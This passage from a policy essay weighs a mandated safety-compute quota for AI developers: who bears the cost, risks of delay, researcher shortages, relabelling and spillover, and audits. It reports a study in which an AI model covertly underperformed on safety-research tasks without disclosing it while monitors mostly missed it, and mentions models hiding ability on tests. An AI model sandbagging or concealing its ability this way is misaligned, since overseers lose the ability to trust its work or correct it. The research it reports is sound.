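- **A larger sacrifice.** Each further point hurts customers more than the last. If society is willing to give up more than about 30 percent of the value of AI services during the 18 months, some of the compute should come from capability research.
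- **Weaker safety research.** If safety research is less than about 14 percent as productive as Gan assumes, a delay mostly means more months of danger, and customers should pay.
- **Customers' needs.** If losing compute quickly becomes painful for customers, capability research should pay.

Who should pay is the same whether the initial chance of catastrophe is 75 percent or 25 percent, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on who should pay.

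Gan applies the first condition to Anthropic and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because excluding compute for free users leaves at least 66 percent, just above the 64 percent at which the answer changes, and some of that may not be research. If research takes 60 percent, the answer again depends on how quickly customers could use the compute freed from capability research.

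The model also has only one developer. It represents rivals by limiting any delay to 12 months, but real rivals might speed up, slow down or hire the developer's researchers.

### The other costs of slowing down

A country that slows its developers may lose its lead. AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore provide a year of extra time at most. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead could also let China steal a more dangerous model.

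The second argument is a good reason to spend on security however fast development goes. The one-year estimate is a much weaker basis for policy. If the true figure is four months, the government would have to notice the gap closing and lift its limits within weeks. Amodei also wants to slow down, but he considers a full stop infeasible and insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

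Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei expects that AI could help cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, even one year's delay would mean many more deaths. Jones's calculation can't show whether a delay would be worth those deaths, because Jones assumes that AI will be built and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer.

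Some people would accept these trade-offs only for measurable dangers. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues for narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks instead of broad ones based on hypothetical risks. A minimum share for safety is a broad restriction, since it applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous model. IFP suggests setting thresholds for automated AI research. If a developer crossed one, incentives would push it to move compute and staff to new uses of AI, or to safety and resilience. This avoids spending money and effort on a danger that never arrives, but the developer may need months to build a safety programme after the warning, when time is shortest.

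### Could safety researchers use more money?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can turn into useful work in a given period. At the scale of today's grants, money seems to be scarcer than the capacity to use it. Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At an average of £450,000 each, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million.

As spending grows, it becomes harder to find enough people to do the work. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, so 1 percent of US GDP would come to more than $500 million for each of them. NIST left a quarter of its 2025 AI money unused while it had vacancies, and Coefficient Giving made part of Resolution's grant depend on how many researchers Resolution could hire.

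Frontier developers can get around this shortage more easily than charities can, because they already employ many people with the right skills. An engineer who trains large models to write software could learn to train them to report their mistakes. A rule that set a minimum share only for compute wouldn't move such engineers to safety work. If safety teams got five times as much compute but no more staff, each researcher would run larger experiments, some of which wouldn't be worth the cost. A good rule would therefore also take into account whether staff had moved to safety work.

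AI agents might ease the shortage by using compute to do research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

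This is strong evidence that money can now buy progress on faults that researchers know how to measure. An agent can try hundreds of fixes and keep the ones that score best. It has no such score for a kind of deception nobody has noticed, so people will still have to decide what to look for and whether a test measures it. The agents also worked on small models, and their methods may not work on the largest ones.

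OpenAI found a more worrying limit in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when it described matching tasks as capability research. The model did not disclose its worse performance. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

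If the same gap held across a whole research programme, a developer would need 1.6 times as much agent work on safety to get the same output. The hidden failures could do more damage than the lost output, because a research team might drop a promising method that an agent had barely tried to make work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. An earlier OpenAI model showed almost no gap, so developers can't assume the next model will be as reliable as the last.

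AI agents that do research let safety work use more compute, but part of any new money has to pay for checking their work. For now, it is probably best to give agents the problems that have reliable tests and keep experienced people on the rest.

### Would a quota buy safety research or new labels?

A developer could raise safety's reported share of its research compute from 6 to 25 percent without reallocating any compute, by reclassifying work that serves both safety and sales, such as teaching models to avoid factual errors. Anthropic counts evenly mixed work as capability research, but a quota would give every company a reason to count it as safety research.

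Capability spillover is a separate problem because it can happen even when everyone is honest. Researchers trying to make a model easier to oversee may discover a better way to train it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows how this could make safety funding harmful. In its theoretical model, a regulator helps competing developers share compute and data, charges them a fee equal to the harm from the faster progress, and spends the fee on alignment research. More alignment research eventually makes the race safe enough that competing developers no longer all expect to lose.

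The plan works only if little of the money ends up advancing capability. In an invented example, every $10 million of real safety work lowers the danger by one unit, and every $10 million that leaks into capability research raises it by three. If 20 percent of a $100 million fund leaks, the danger falls by eight units and rises by six, for a net drop of two. If 30 percent leaks, it falls by seven and rises by nine, for a net increase of two, and doubling the fund would double that increase. Kapelko concludes that the hard part at first is finding projects that don't speed up the race, not finding the money.

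Gan also found that spillover, where safety work advances capability, mattered more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. Without spillover, a regulator could fix the division of compute in advance and do almost as well as one who knew exactly how productive the research would be. With spillover, the chance of catastrophe could be about six percentage points higher than under a fully informed regulator. Funders could therefore learn a lot by measuring spillover before they argue about the exact size of a quota.

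To stop developers from relabelling capability research as safety research, AI Futures Project mainly proposes that compute count as safety research only if the developer publishes the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. A secret capability experiment might cost $10 million and give the company a $15 million advantage, which makes it worth running. If the company ran it under the safety quota, rivals could read the results the next day, and if that shrank the advantage to $3 million, the company would lose $7 million. It would lose much less by publishing real safety research.

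AI Futures Project acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. Developers would avoid using their newest code and methods in experiments they had to publish, so the research might be less informative about their most capable models. Exceptions would help, but developers could use them to hide capability work. Publishing capability discoveries could speed up the whole industry, even if no single company gained an advantage.

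An auditor inside the company could find some of what publication does not reveal. If safety's share of research compute really rises from 6 to 25 percent, capability's share must fall from 94 to 75 percent. The auditor could check which of the largest capability projects from before the quota had lost compute, which had ended and which had only been renamed. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised. Those evaluators could do this check.

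Enforcing a safety quota would require better records than developers seem to keep. Anthropic told investors that it plans compute as a total, not "by individual workload", and its 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels, Gan notes. An auditor who arrived after a quota took effect would have few earlier figures to compare with the new ones. Regulators should therefore require consistent records for some months before they set a minimum.

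Test results could help auditors judge doubtful projects. Kapelko measures spillover by how closely a project's gains follow models' general ability across many tests. If a new "honesty" method raised scores in mathematics and programming as much as it raised honesty, an auditor would have good reason to question the label. But a method can be valuable for safety and still make a model more capable, so a high spillover score should lead to closer examination rather than automatic rejection.

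Regulators could also measure the capabilities of the models that developers use internally. If the share that developers reported for safety quadrupled and capabilities kept advancing at the same rate, one likely explanation would be that developers had relabelled other work as safety, though cheaper training methods could have the same effect. Developers might make their models underperform on these tests, so AI Futures Project suggests training the models further on the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability.

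None of these checks has been fully tested with a compulsory quota, which is a strong reason to start small. AI Futures Project proposes starting with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if developers used all of it for capability research. The government would adjust the rules until the published work showed real progress on safety, and only then raise the minimum towards 25 percent.
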